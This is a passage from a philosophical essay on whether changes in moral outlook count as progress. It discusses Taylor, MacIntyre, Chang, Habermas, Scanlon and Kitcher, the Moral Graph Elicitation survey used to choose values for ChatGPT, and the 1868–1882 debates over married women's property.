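Students who ask for neutral criteria in a moral dispute want what Taylor calls an apodeictic argument, one that would refute opponents whatever their outlook. No such argument will work against someone who clearly and wholeheartedly rejects one's basic values. But Taylor thinks few opponents are like that. He recommends arguing ad hominem, by which he means starting from what the other person already accepts or could not lucidly reject. (The phrase more often means attacking a person's character instead of their argument.)

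Taylor's example is an argument with a Nazi. The Nazis did not openly deny that murder is wrong. They claimed that their victims were not really of the same species, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. They would not have needed these excuses if they had rejected the ban on murder, so a critic can start from the ban and attack the excuses. This can show that a fanatic is wrong even if it does not persuade him.

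Like reflective equilibrium, this method looks conservative, because every argument starts from what people already believe. John Stuart Mill complained that moral theories based on intuition would prevent people's working principles from ever changing. Taylor replies that people have commitments they can't put into words, and that much moral argument consists in bringing these out. A commitment they have only half recognised may overturn a view they hold explicitly. This answers the objection where people have such commitments, but the town that blamed whole families, toddlers and the sick might have very few.

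### Explaining a rival view

Taylor takes the idea of a transition argument from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (2006, first published in 1977). On MacIntyre's view, a comparison of two theories should include how well each explains the other. People often compare only how well each accounts for the facts.

Taylor illustrates this with the physics of motion. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Philosophers in Padua looked in vain for something that kept pushing it. In theories based on inertia, continued motion needs no such explanation. Someone who adopts inertia can explain the cannonball's flight, and can also see that the Aristotelians kept getting stuck because they were looking for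 a cause that does not exist. Nobody can tell a similarly convincing story in which a physicist gives up inertia and then understands what was wrong with it. This asymmetry makes the move from Aristotle to Galileo a gain.

Taylor's example is scientific, but the town could serve as a moral one. Residents who excused the thief's son but blamed the children born outside marriage had to keep finding reasons why the children were different from him. If people deserve blame only for what they can control, that explains why those reasons never convinced anyone for long.

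An outlook can also lose to a rival because it cannot explain the rival's success, even if it has no trouble by its own standards. According to Taylor, science before Galileo was a search for a meaningful order in the universe and for people's proper place in it. Galileo's successors looked for mechanisms, which people could put to many uses. Each side could call the other a failure by its own standards, and ecological critics still say that modern technology has not taught anyone to live in harmony with nature. Taylor thinks neither side would have won if they had argued before either had any results. But the older science allowed for only minor practical discoveries, because its followers believed that material things never fully match the ideal Forms behind them. It could not explain how exact, universal laws could give people so much power over nature. Its defenders could not dismiss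 that power as irrelevant either, because everyone already knows that understanding something often means being able to do things with it.

Taylor sees a similar pattern in changing attitudes to cruel punishment. Michel Foucault's history of punishment opens with the torture and execution of a parricide in the mid-eighteenth century. Few parents today would openly take their children to such a spectacle. People at the time recognised a reason against inflicting pain, but they thought a punishment had to undo the crime and restore an order that society shared with the cosmos, and a crime as terrible as parricide called for a great deal of pain. Once people have good reason to give up that picture of the cosmos, they lose the consideration that used to outweigh the pain but still have the reason against inflicting it.

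This is a good argument against anyone who relied on the old cosmology, provided the change in cosmology was itself rational, as Taylor believes it was. It has no force against someone who favours cruel punishments as a deterrent. Taylor also accepts that other causes contributed, including some that Foucault considered sinister.

### Steps that remove an error

In the examples so far, people trust the new outlook because it explains more than the old one. Taylor thinks that people can sometimes reason in the opposite direction, and trust an outlook because of the step that led to it. He imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He shakes his head, rubs his eyes and looks again, and still sees it. "There is definitely a pink elephant" is far less likely than "maybe there is, maybe not", but he believes the first claim anyway, because he knows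 that rubbing his eyes and looking carefully helps him see better.

What Charles Taylor calls an error-reducing move might remove a contradiction, clear up a confusion, or take account of a relevant fact that someone had ignored. For example, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her, and he has vaguely assumed that nobody can resent a person they love. When he realises that the two feelings are compatible, he can see how strong his love is. He trusts his new view of himself because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

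Joe learns something about his feelings, but Pete's values change. Pete screams at his parents, treats his younger siblings with contempt and constantly feels cheated. He eventually realises that he has been assuming he is owed more because he is the eldest. He would never have agreed to that principle if someone had stated it, and he gives it up once he sees it clearly. His view of what family members owe each other has changed, and he considers this moral growth.

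Other people can help with such a step. A friend might suggest to Joe that he is confusing two things, or a social worker might put Pete's hidden assumption into words. Taylor believes this is the most common kind of practical reasoning, and says the transition justifies itself if the person accepts the interpretation.

Calling Pete's change error-reducing seems too strong, because his agreement with the new description of his old feelings does not establish that he was in error before. His parents had already given the social worker that description, and they presumably wanted a quieter house. They may have been right, but if they really did favour the younger children, Pete has merely learned to blame himself for a reasonable complaint.

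Ruth may have made a step of this kind. Suppose she had mistaken her colleagues' admiration for friendship, and realized this when hardly any of them rang during her year away. This would be a reason to think her new priorities are an improvement, and her earlier self could have understood it. If she was never confused about anything, this argument doesn't support her change, though she may still have improved.

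### Better without being final

The conclusion of a transition argument is only that people who hold one particular view would do better to move to another, which Taylor calls "less false". A proof that gravity weakens with the square of distance, by contrast, rules out every other formula. A transition argument need not persuade people who hold some third view, and a still better view may turn up later. Pete, for example, could come to think that an eldest child who spends years looking after the others is owed something after all, without going back to his old resentment. MacIntyre, whom Taylor quotes, says that the most anyone can claim is to have "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far".

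The sociologist Craig Calhoun, in *Morality, Identity, and Historical Explanation*, welcomes this focus on what he calls epistemic gain, which allows a historian to assess each transition without assuming that the whole series adds up to progress. But he also points out that Taylor says much less about loss. For instance, the rationalism of Descartes may have weakened people's ability to appreciate ambiguity. This is a serious gap, because a step can correct a mistake and still leave someone worse off overall. Anyone who uses a transition argument to show a gain in some respect still has to ask what the person gave up.

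### How a tradition survives or loses a crisis

MacIntyre begins with crises in ordinary life. A man who believed his colleagues valued him highly is suddenly fired. Someone falls out of love and cannot understand how they were so mistaken about the other person. Evidence that had looked clear turns out to fit a rival interpretation equally well.

*Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) explains that to recover from a mistaken belief, people have to replace it and also understand how they could sensibly have held it and why it misled them. Otherwise they have no reason to trust their judgement now. MacIntyre asks the same of intellectual and religious traditions. To get through a crisis, a tradition's members have to solve the problem that caused it, explain why their earlier beliefs left them open to it, and show how the solution and the explanation fit into the tradition's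 larger history.

If the adherents of a tradition in crisis cannot resolve the crisis themselves, a rival tradition may have what they need. *MacIntyre narrative rationality and faith* (2001) describes conversion from one religious tradition to another in such a case as a move towards greater intelligibility, not an irrational choice. Getting through a crisis shows that a tradition's claims are justified in that case, but the tradition may fail in the next crisis.

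MacIntyre denies that anyone can reason from outside all traditions, so anyone who writes a history of a tradition's success or failure takes a side. Lutz recounts MacIntyre's history of Catholic thought after Thomas Aquinas, in which leading Catholic thinkers harmed their tradition with changes they took to be improvements. Aquinas's critics did not prevail by argument alone, since condemnations at Paris and Oxford in 1277 had made some of his views dangerous to teach, and that is a fair reason to doubt that the change was a gain. However, MacIntyre defends the tradition of Aquinas, and an admirer of the later thinkers would presumably write a different history. The asymmetry therefore has to hold in the best history that each side can write.

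MacIntyre also warns against becoming too confident after a crisis. Jane Austen's Emma discovers that she was wrong and immediately becomes certain of a new view, whereas Hamlet learns that his standards for judging what is true may fail him again. MacIntyre thinks philosophers have usually responded as Emma does. Many converts do too, including those who leave one sect and soon join another.

### A value that includes two others

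Sometimes the difficulty is that two values conflict and a person has good reason to keep both. For example, a man who cares about both honesty and tact might be blunt with one friend about their writing and evasive with the next, and regret it both times.

Chang (2004) argues in *All Things Considered* that when people judge one option better than another all things considered, they rely on a more comprehensive value that includes the competing considerations as parts. Such a value could settle the conflict between them. Suppose a philosophy department is choosing between two candidates, one more original and the other with a better sense of history. Philosophical talent includes both qualities and may determine that originality counts for more. Chang argues that the two qualities could not determine their own importance, because the importance of a consideration varies with what matters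 in the situation.

The comprehensive value does not need a name. Chang imagines two secretaries in 1950 comparing their bosses' behaviour. They agree that demanding sexual favours is worse than treating predatory behaviour as a joke, but they can disagree about less obvious cases. They are already judging by what people later called sexual harassment.

For the man who prizes honesty and tact, the comprehensive value might be caring about a friend's work. He would then tell a friend that her plot fails while she can still rewrite it, choose a good moment to do so, and say little about the flaws of a book already in the shops. He would also understand why bluntness and evasion had both felt wrong. Chang's argument is about judgements at one time, but here it supports a claim about change. His new outlook explains the difficulties of the old one, as inertia did for the Aristotelians. (Klingefjord,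 Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, drew on Taylor and Chang when they asked people which of two values was wiser.)

Sam's leader could abuse this idea by announcing that "true freedom" includes both independence and obedience. Chang anticipates this worry and discusses "Frankenstein" values that someone has merely stitched together. Her test is whether a person could be mistaken about how much each part matters. If a beauty pageant's scoring expresses a real, if dated, idea of femininity, a judge who gives 90 per cent of the marks for poise in a swimsuit has made a mistake, but if the scoring is just a formula, the judge has only chosen a different one. "True freedom" fails the test if it requires whatever the leader says on the day. But as the pageant also shows, a value can pass by having the right kind of unity and still not be worth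 holding.

### Two people who escaped from confusion

Clare spent four years in Sam's sect and then left. She now values her own judgement as much as Sam once did. Both say they used to be confused. Sam says he mistook pride for independence and that deciding everything for himself had worn him out, while Clare says she mistook fear for devotion. Each can also explain the other's choice, since Sam thinks pride drew Clare away and Clare thinks fear keeps Sam in the sect.

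Steele (2003), in *Ricoeur versus Taylor on Language and Narrative*, quotes Taylor describing arguments like theirs as "contesting between interpretations of what I have been living". Taylor adds that one person can convince another only by changing how the other reads their own life story. This account fits personal arguments well, but it also fits what the sect did to Sam. The asymmetry has to come from something other than each of them having a new story and believing it.

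One test is how well each story explains the earlier trouble. If the leader blames a member's sleepless nights on weak devotion and her good nights on complacency, his explanation would fit anything, so we learn very little from it. Clare's explanation could be wrong, because if fear was keeping her awake, she should have slept better on visits home. If she did, she has evidence for her explanation that the leader lacks for his.

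Sam and Clare must each also explain why the other is doing well. Suppose Sam's sect teaches that people who leave fall apart, but Clare left and has not. Sam can say that her contentment is shallow, and she can say that his comes from constant approval and never having to decide anything. Neither explanation gives its side an advantage so far. But Sam probably explains the contentment of people in rival sects the same way Clare explains his, so he has to say why his own case is different. This argument is ad hominem in Taylor's sense because it uses only what Sam already believes.

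The clearest asymmetry would come from a relevant fact that one of them had not taken into account. Suppose Clare saw accounts showing that the leader spent the members' savings on himself while telling them the money fed the poor. Sam has not seen the accounts, but he still thinks that lying and stealing are wrong. Clare could not return to her old trust without forgetting or excusing what the leader did. This argument does not assume that independence is better than obedience, so it shows only that she was right to stop trusting this leader. It does not count against a monk's obedience to an honest abbot. It also does not favour everyone who leaves. If a new boyfriend had worn Clare down until she agreed that the sect was evil, her story of escape would deserve no more trust than Sam's.

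Without such a fact, the dispute is about who was confused, and it is hard to say who should decide. Taylor leaves it to the people themselves to recognise their confusion, but Sam sincerely believes that he has recognised his. If outsiders decide, they may call any outlook they dislike a confusion. Steele discusses Susan Glaspell's story "A Jury of Her Peers", in which the sheriff suspects a farmer's wife of strangling her husband. The men call her mad, and at first the two women waiting in her kitchen have no other explanation. Then they notice her dirty towels and the botched stitching in her quilt, and work out that her husband had tormented her for years and finally killed her pet bird. They do not want to believe it, because it threatens the stories they themselves live by. Their conclusion is credible partly because it explains details that madness does not, and partly because they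 resisted it.

It also helps to ask how much of a change the discovery supports. Perhaps Sam, as a student, mistakenly thought that an independent person never takes advice. Realising his mistake would be a gain, but it would give him a reason to listen to other people more, not to obey one man in everything. If Clare obeyed only because she mistook fear for devotion, seeing the mistake removes her whole reason for obeying. On these assumptions, the discovery justifies most of Clare's change but very little of Sam's. If their confusions cannot be stated this precisely, Taylor's method may fail to distinguish the two cases.

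### Too little common ground

Sam and Clare grew up in the same society and probably still share most of their moral beliefs. Taylor admits that people from very different cultures may have no such shared beliefs to argue from, and that where the gap is radical, practical reason is "certainly powerless". Cortés thought that the Aztecs worshipped the devil. Taylor says that people today also have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, but are too committed to pluralism to speak as bluntly as Cortés did.

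He does not think anyone can know in advance which gaps are too wide. In some communities, men believe that family honour can require them to kill a kinswoman who has lost her chastity. Quoting Mill to these men would be useless, but they can start to ask what true honour is if they take seriously that other peoples understand honour differently and that honour has to fit with what God demands. Nineteenth-century opponents of votes for women could already imagine equality, so they had to argue that it was unfortunately impossible. Experience could then disprove their reasons, such as the claim that women were less capable.

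Taylor suspects that people everywhere regard human beings as especially important, and that ideas of equal rights build on this. He admits that the claim is vague, and notes that it is compatible even with human sacrifice, since a society may regard people as special because they are proper food for the gods. An argument can start from such common ground, but the common ground does not determine its conclusion.

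Some people know two cultures from the inside. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes MacIntyre's example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the indigenous Irish community and that of the English plantation owners. Such a person is well placed to notice if one outlook explains the other's difficulties but not the reverse, though there may be no such asymmetry.

Calhoun quotes Taylor's remark that it is hard to see why radical criticism should stop at the borders of one's own society. People who believe in equal respect do not regard their condemnation of slavery as a local custom, and consistency may require them to condemn it everywhere. But a transition argument has to start from something the people they condemn accept, so their conviction is not one.

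Taylor is most confident about the step of realising that one's own culture is one among many. He calls it a gain in understanding even if it makes people unhappier and they lose something valuable, and he admits that people may need more than argument to reach it. Sam's leader could say much the same about joining the sect. But a visitor can confirm, without first converting to anything, that other cultures exist and that people live human lives in them. The visitor may then conclude that their own customs are not the only possible ones and still have no argument that another culture's are better.

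## An experiment asking people which values are wiser

Taylor relies on the people in a dispute to recognise who has gained something, which doesn't help much when Sam and Clare both claim they have. In Klingefjord and colleagues' survey method, Moral Graph Elicitation, members of the public instead judge whether a move from one value to another makes a person wiser. The aim was to find out which values an AI model should follow when it answers difficult requests. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, funded the work.

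Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging people's values or counting votes for them, though either would be simpler. They argue that both methods ignore context, since a single person in a city may need different values from someone with a large family in a small town. They also argue that both ignore moral learning, and that averaging would mean "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

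### From a hard request to a values card

Each of the 500 American participants picked one of three requests that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

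Many people begin with a slogan or a rule. To find the value behind it, the chatbot asked what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. Each time, it asked what the person living by the rule paid attention to. It tried to leave out anything that mattered only as a means to something else.

The result was a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when making a certain kind of choice. A card is more exact than a word like "honesty". In a talk on the method, Klingefjord describes two people who try to be honest, one by checking whether others might misread their words and the other by checking their evidence. These count as different values in the survey. Almost everyone (97 per cent) produced a card.

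The paper prints one interview in full, and it shows how the method can lose part of what a participant values. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. After several questions, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was about ChatGPT's conversations with her, although the survey was meant to guide a model that everyone would use. It then thanked her for the card without resolving her objection. Klingefjord and colleagues say that an advantage of the interviews is that they reach the values behind people's ideology, and this one did turn a verdict on abortion into something more people could accept.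 But the card leaves out her concern that people should not follow a false religion.

### What "wiser" means

The researchers merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85 values. GPT-4 picked out pairs in which one value might be an improved version of the other, and wrote a short story about someone who moved between them. Each participant read three of these stories and judged whether the person in them had become wiser. The paper's definition, slightly reworded, is:

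A person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B there. For example, A may have clarified what was really important about B, or balanced B adequately with other important values.

Clarifying comes from Taylor's idea of a gain in understanding, and balancing comes from Chang's idea of more comprehensive values. In one story, the narrator used to rely on discipline to get through routines, which left them exhausted. After talking with a friend about astronomy, the narrator read about it for hours without effort and concluded that curiosity was a better way to grow. Participants agreed that this was a gain where motivation is the problem, since both values are about achieving something and curiosity serves that better.

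They did not rank curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between those two a shift in focus, in which someone decides that a different good matters. Ruth's change may be a shift of this kind. If she was never confused and just came to care more about company than status, the graph would rank neither value above the other.

The words "really" and "adequately" are important here. Sam has learned to obey and no longer feels any need for his own judgement. He would say that obedience clarified what he had wanted all along, so he considers it wiser. The definition is right about that, because it only describes what it is for a person to consider a value wiser. Whether anything really became clearer to him is a separate question, and in the survey, other people answer questions of that kind.

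### How the judgements are combined

The judgements form a network called a moral graph. Each link runs from one value to another that participants consider wiser in a particular context. According to the paper, a link needs a majority. An earlier report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, describes a stricter rule, under which the researchers dropped a link if a substantial minority thought it should run the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Participants could call a move from one value to another a gain, a loss or a change to an unrelated concern, or say they were unsure. The researchers had enough answers for 71 links at that point, and dropped only 2 of them because participants disagreed about the direction.

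To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, a formula developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if links lead to it from other values with high scores. Suppose 100 people answer the question about homework and name four values between them. They agree that curiosity is wiser than discipline and wiser than rewards, and that finding out what is troubling the child is wiser than curiosity. (These numbers are invented.)

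| Value | People who named it | Links leading to it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 45 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Rewards | 30 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Curiosity | 20 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Finding out what is troubling the child | 5 | 1 | 0.41 |

Each score is the fraction of time that someone wandering through the graph would spend at that value. At every step they follow a link to a wiser value with a probability of 0.85, and otherwise jump to one of the four values at random. If there is no link to follow, they always jump. Discipline and rewards have the same score, s, which comes only from random jumps. Curiosity's score is s from random jumps plus 0.85s each from discipline and rewards, or 2.7s in total. The score for finding out what is troubling the child is s + 0.85 × 2.7s, or about 3.3s. The four scores add up to 1, so s is about 0.125.

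Discipline would win a popularity vote and curiosity would win a count of links, but PageRank puts first a value that only five people named, because the support for curiosity passes on to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know and then following the recommendations.

Participants' votes still decide each link, but they vote on moves between values, not on the values themselves. A single link can change the result. Without the last link in the example, finding out what is troubling the child would fall from 0.41 to 0.18, and curiosity would win. The formula also assumes that if curiosity improves on discipline, and a third value improves on curiosity, then the third value improves on discipline too, even if nobody has compared those two. Klingefjord and colleagues say this seems to hold over one step and needs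 more research. In the real trial, 500 people read three stories each and the final graph had 100 links, so each link received at most about 15 judgements on average.

### What the trial found

The sample matched the American population by age, sex and political affiliation, and the survey took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of people felt the process represented them well, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers were highly ideological were just as likely as the rest to say their final values expressed what they cared about. The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat chose different values and then judged the same third value to be wiser than their own.

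The paper also reports that 89 per cent of participants thought the result fair, but it describes this figure in three ways. According to the abstract, they thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. The results section says that participants saw their value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and that 89 per cent agreed their value was in a fair position. An appendix says that 89 per cent of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. This last claim is much stronger, since someone who loses an election can call it fair and still think the wrong candidate won. The results section gives the most detailed account of what participants saw, so the safest reading is that they were judging the position of one value relative to two others, out of 85 in total.

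Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the method would give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. They found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 of them (22 per cent). As more participants' judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

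This result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one topic. The 60 conversations produced 20 different values, so experience did not lead these women to a common view. The woman who was offered "Religious Adherence" seems to have had relevant experience too, since she had once thought she was pregnant and said she would have had an abortion. Her value lost to one called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which puts more weight on a person's own conscience. The rise of "Informed Autonomy" shows that PageRank can promote a value held by people with experience, but not that it reliably identifies what they learned from that experience.

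Participants also chose which values would be wise to apply to their request. They picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that request and 38.3 per cent of those written for the other two requests. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards apply well to new situations. But if cards about abortion suit a question about homework equally well, they may be less specific to their context than they were meant to be.

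### Agreement and the stories behind it

None of these figures measures whether a change that participants called wiser was an improvement. Suppose the researchers had run the survey in the town thirty years ago. Most residents might have agreed that someone who learned to put the sanctity of marriage above pity for a child had become wiser, and they might have felt very well represented. Their agreement would be some evidence, because they were judging a stranger's change and had less at stake than Sam does in judging his own, but the survey could not correct a mistake that nearly all of them shared.

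Klingefjord and colleagues, like Taylor, want only to justify each step locally. They can also say that participants respond to a reason and not just to a value they happen to like, because each story explains why the person changed. This is the method's main advantage over a vote, but it also makes the method depend heavily on the quality of the stories.

GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers wrote its instructions so that each move would look like a plausible gain. The narrator who gave up discipline found it exhausting and found curiosity effortless because GPT-4 wrote the story that way. Participants could reasonably agree that this narrator had learned something, but we can infer little from their agreement about a boy who won't do his homework. Sam similarly says that deciding everything for himself wore him out and that obedience brought him peace, and a language model could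 presumably turn his account into a persuasive story.

Evidence also suggests that people are easily swayed by such a model. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgements about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it gave no argument. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases can affect their method, and suggest using participants' own stories of how their values changed.

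A simple check would be to write an equally good story for the opposite move, from curiosity to discipline, and see whether a similar group of people also agreed with that. The paper reports no systematic comparison of this kind. The Meaning Alignment Institute recognises the danger, saying that letting a superintelligent AI extend the graph would be safe only if the AI could not produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. The trial did not establish that GPT-4 meets this condition. One reader of Ryan Lowe's post announcing the work, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, asked whether the team had data on what happens when the process is varied, which still seems the most useful thing to find out.

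### Other people, other countries and later work

The participants were all Americans, surveyed in 2023. Klingefjord and colleagues say it is not yet known how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China. Even within the United States, a small group's value could stay low in the graph because most participants lack the experience to see its point. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study in which historically disadvantaged Americans discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own. Li also warns that participatory methods may favour communities better equipped to take part. The links in a moral graph apply only in particular contexts, which protects small groups to some extent, but most participants still have to agree that a different context calls for a different value.

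People may also want different things from an AI model than from a person. The chatbot asked participants which values they would use themselves, and the paper concedes that the best values for a model may differ. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, cite studies showing that people sometimes judge humans and AI systems differently. For example, a friend who shares the girl's faith might rightly urge her to consult it, but many people would not want ChatGPT to do the same.

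Nobody in the trial used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once graphs had consequences that some people disliked. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train such a model and have paid reviewers evaluate it, but the project's final report gives no results. *WiseLLama-8B* says that the model the institute released in 2024 was trained on artificial conversations. A language model had identified what mattered in each conversation, so the released model does not test whether the participants' judgements make a good guide.

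No other group is known to have replicated the trial. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers the OpenAI programme behind the trial, finds that AI companies have explored democratic methods of this kind but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. The method's inventors still do not know whether it can work for larger and more diverse populations, as Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025).

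## Justification to everyone affected

Some philosophers think a change in shared norms is an improvement if the new norm can be justified to everyone affected, including people to whom the old one could not be justified. They don't think counting people should settle the question, because a survey of values can let a majority outvote the few whom a norm hurts. Their account is community-based because it depends on justification to everyone who lives under the norm, not on one person's reflection.

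### Three tests

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas begins with what people do when a norm they used to share is in dispute and they try to reach a new agreement by giving reasons. He calls this discourse. Among its rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, are that anyone able to speak and act may take part, that participants may question any claim and express any need, and that nobody may use force or pressure to stop them. His test for a norm, slightly reworded, is:

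> A norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values.

Habermas wants the people concerned to carry out this test together, and he criticised Rawls for designing a just society "on the drafting table". Habermas (1998) writes that an agreement depends on each individual's own "yes" or "no", which nobody else can give for them. But nobody can hold a discussion with everyone a norm affects, some of whom are not yet born, so Habermas allows participants to imagine what absent people would say. If two people may do this for the rest of humanity, their discussion differs little from the reasoning of one philosopher alone.

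Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. To apply this test, one compares objections person by person. I cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens me if every alternative would burden someone else more. Minor benefits to many people cannot be added together to outweigh one person's serious burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that the test is whether someone could reasonably object, so cruelty is wrong even if the victim never does.

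Scanlon called this view contractualism. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks morality rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. His test therefore does not require discussion, although talking to people is often the best way to learn what their reasons are.

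Philip Kitcher, drawing on the American pragmatist John Dewey, designed a test specifically for changes, which he calls democratic contractualism. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists its eleven principles. An inquiry starts when a person or group resents something that accepted morality permits. An urgent complaint calls for an "ideal conversation", which represents all stakeholders' perspectives, relies on the best information available, and requires participants to engage with one another sympathetically. A response is justified if participants in such a conversation would endorse the move from the old situation to the new one. The change is progressive if it would survive an endless series of further justified changes.

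Kitcher's test begins with an actual complaint and ends with a hypothetical agreement, but he intends real people to use it. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he calls France's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start.

### Husbands and their wives' property

English common law treated a married couple as one person. When a woman married, her money and goods became her husband's, as did anything she earned afterwards. He also took the income from her land, but he could not dispose of the land without her consent. In return, he had to maintain and protect her, as Lord Penzance told the House of Lords in 1869 (Hansard). Rich families avoided the rule with marriage settlements, which placed a wife's property in trust, but poorer families could not afford them. An Act of 1870 let wives keep their earnings. The Act of 1882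 let them own and dispose of all kinds of property as single women could (Hayward 2017, *Married Women's Property Act 1882*).

An earlier bill, in 1868, would have done much the same. Hansard's *bill 89 second reading* records the arguments of the MPs, who were all men elected only by men. Mr Lopes, who opposed the bill, said that husbands were the most competent people to manage a couple's property. Jacob Bright replied that widows and unmarried women already managed theirs successfully. Lopes also claimed that 499 out of 500 working-class women did not have a halfpenny of their own, and Mr Melly answered that 800,000 women were earning weekly wages in factories. Mr Karslake warned that a family with two heads would fall into discord, but he also recommended settlements, which already gave rich wives separate property.

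Lopes also argued that a bad husband would get hold of his wife's money whatever the law was. According to The Spectator that week, Robert Lowe suggested that the law must have given the husband the money in advance to spare him the temptation of extorting it. Finally, Lopes believed that the married women of England would oppose the bill if asked.

Habermas's insistence on real discussion has most force here, because nobody had asked the wives. The old rule fails his test if wives could not freely have accepted its effects on them, and a debate that excluded them could not show that they would have accepted them. But an all-male Parliament also passed the Acts of 1870 and 1882. Women's petitions and lobbying brought some of their reasons into the debate without giving them an equal part in it. On a strict reading of Habermas, those debates could not establish that the new rule was valid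 either. Only later discussions that women were free to join could establish that.

Scanlon's comparison gives a quicker answer. Under the old rule, a woman could lose everything she earned to a husband who spent it on drink. Even a generous man's wife could object, because her security depended on his good nature, and Scanlon counts people's reasons for wanting assurance about how others will treat them. The husband's objections to the new rule are weaker. He might fairly complain about paying the debts of a wife whose money he did not control, but John Stuart Mill, then an MP, accepted that wives would have to be liable for their own debts. A wife could still let her husband manage her money under the new rule if she preferred, while the old rule usually prevented her from keeping it even if she wanted to.

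In Kitcher's view, the inquiry should have begun in the 1850s, when campaigners including Bessie Rayner Parkes petitioned for reform of married women's property law. In 1857 Parliament let legally separated wives keep their earnings. According to the University of Birmingham's *Bessie Rayner Parkes and The Married Women's Property Act*, opponents then argued that Parliament need not provide for other wives. In an ideal conversation, wives would have been present to answer, and the evidence would have refuted the claim that working women owned nothing. The men would also have had to consider sympathetically what it was like to live under the law.

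The new rule does well on all three tests, but the legislators' values may not have improved much. Ben Griffin shows in *Class, Gender, and Liberalism in Parliament, 1868–1882* (2003) that even some supporters of the most radical reform wanted to leave men in charge. The Acts passed largely because politicians could treat abuse as a failing of the poor and assume that their own homes would not change. Anyone judging the change therefore has to say whether they mean the law or the outlook of the people who voted for it.

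### The shamed children

In the town, the old norm could not be justified to the children born outside marriage. Married residents have some reason to want others to respect marriage, but they can honour it without making an outcast of anybody. The child's burden is far heavier, and the child can do nothing to avoid it. When Scanlon explains why promises bind, he gives weight to whether a burden can be avoided, since a person who does not want the burden of a promise can decline to make one. If the shaming deterred some couples, that would count in the norm's favour, but the small benefits to many families could not simply be added together and set against one child's misery.

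Scanlon's test also gives a reason to doubt the custom in the town that blames whole families, toddlers and the sick, where reflective equilibrium gave little. On Scanlon's view, the thief's son has a reason to reject the custom even if everyone, including him, thinks he deserves the blame.

Kitcher has more trouble with that boy's case, because his method normally starts from a complaint. He calls it false consciousness when people accept that certain ways of living are not for them, although they could have flourished in them. His main example is the position of women, and Lopes may have been right that many wives would have defended the old law. Kitcher's remedy is for societies to review such restrictions periodically, even if nobody objects. Benedict Lane argues in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* that Kitcher is not entitled to this remedy if the conversation alone determines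 what counts as progress, because without a complaint or a standard outside the conversation, the review has nothing to correct. Lane would accept that consequence, but it seems hard to accept, because a community would then have less reason to reconsider the more thoroughly it had taught its victims to accept their place.

The shaming in the original town faded over thirty years without anyone holding an inquiry, so the change passes Scanlon's and Kitcher's tests only in the sense that the new norm would stand up to scrutiny. Habermas would want the residents to discuss the change now. Adults who were shamed as children could say what it did to them, and the older people who still disapprove would have to be free to say so.

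### Whether "reasonable" already contains the answer

Critics suspect that Scanlon's test is redundant. They argue that anyone can reasonably reject a principle that permits wrong actions, so we must know which actions are wrong before we use the test, and then we no longer need it. Contractualists reply that "it is wrong" is not an admissible objection, because wrongness is not something that happens to a person. A wife can object that the law gives her husband control of her earnings, and a husband can object that a new law burdens him, but neither can object merely that the other's proposal is unjust. *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* (Suikkanen 2005) also defends Scanlon against this charge.

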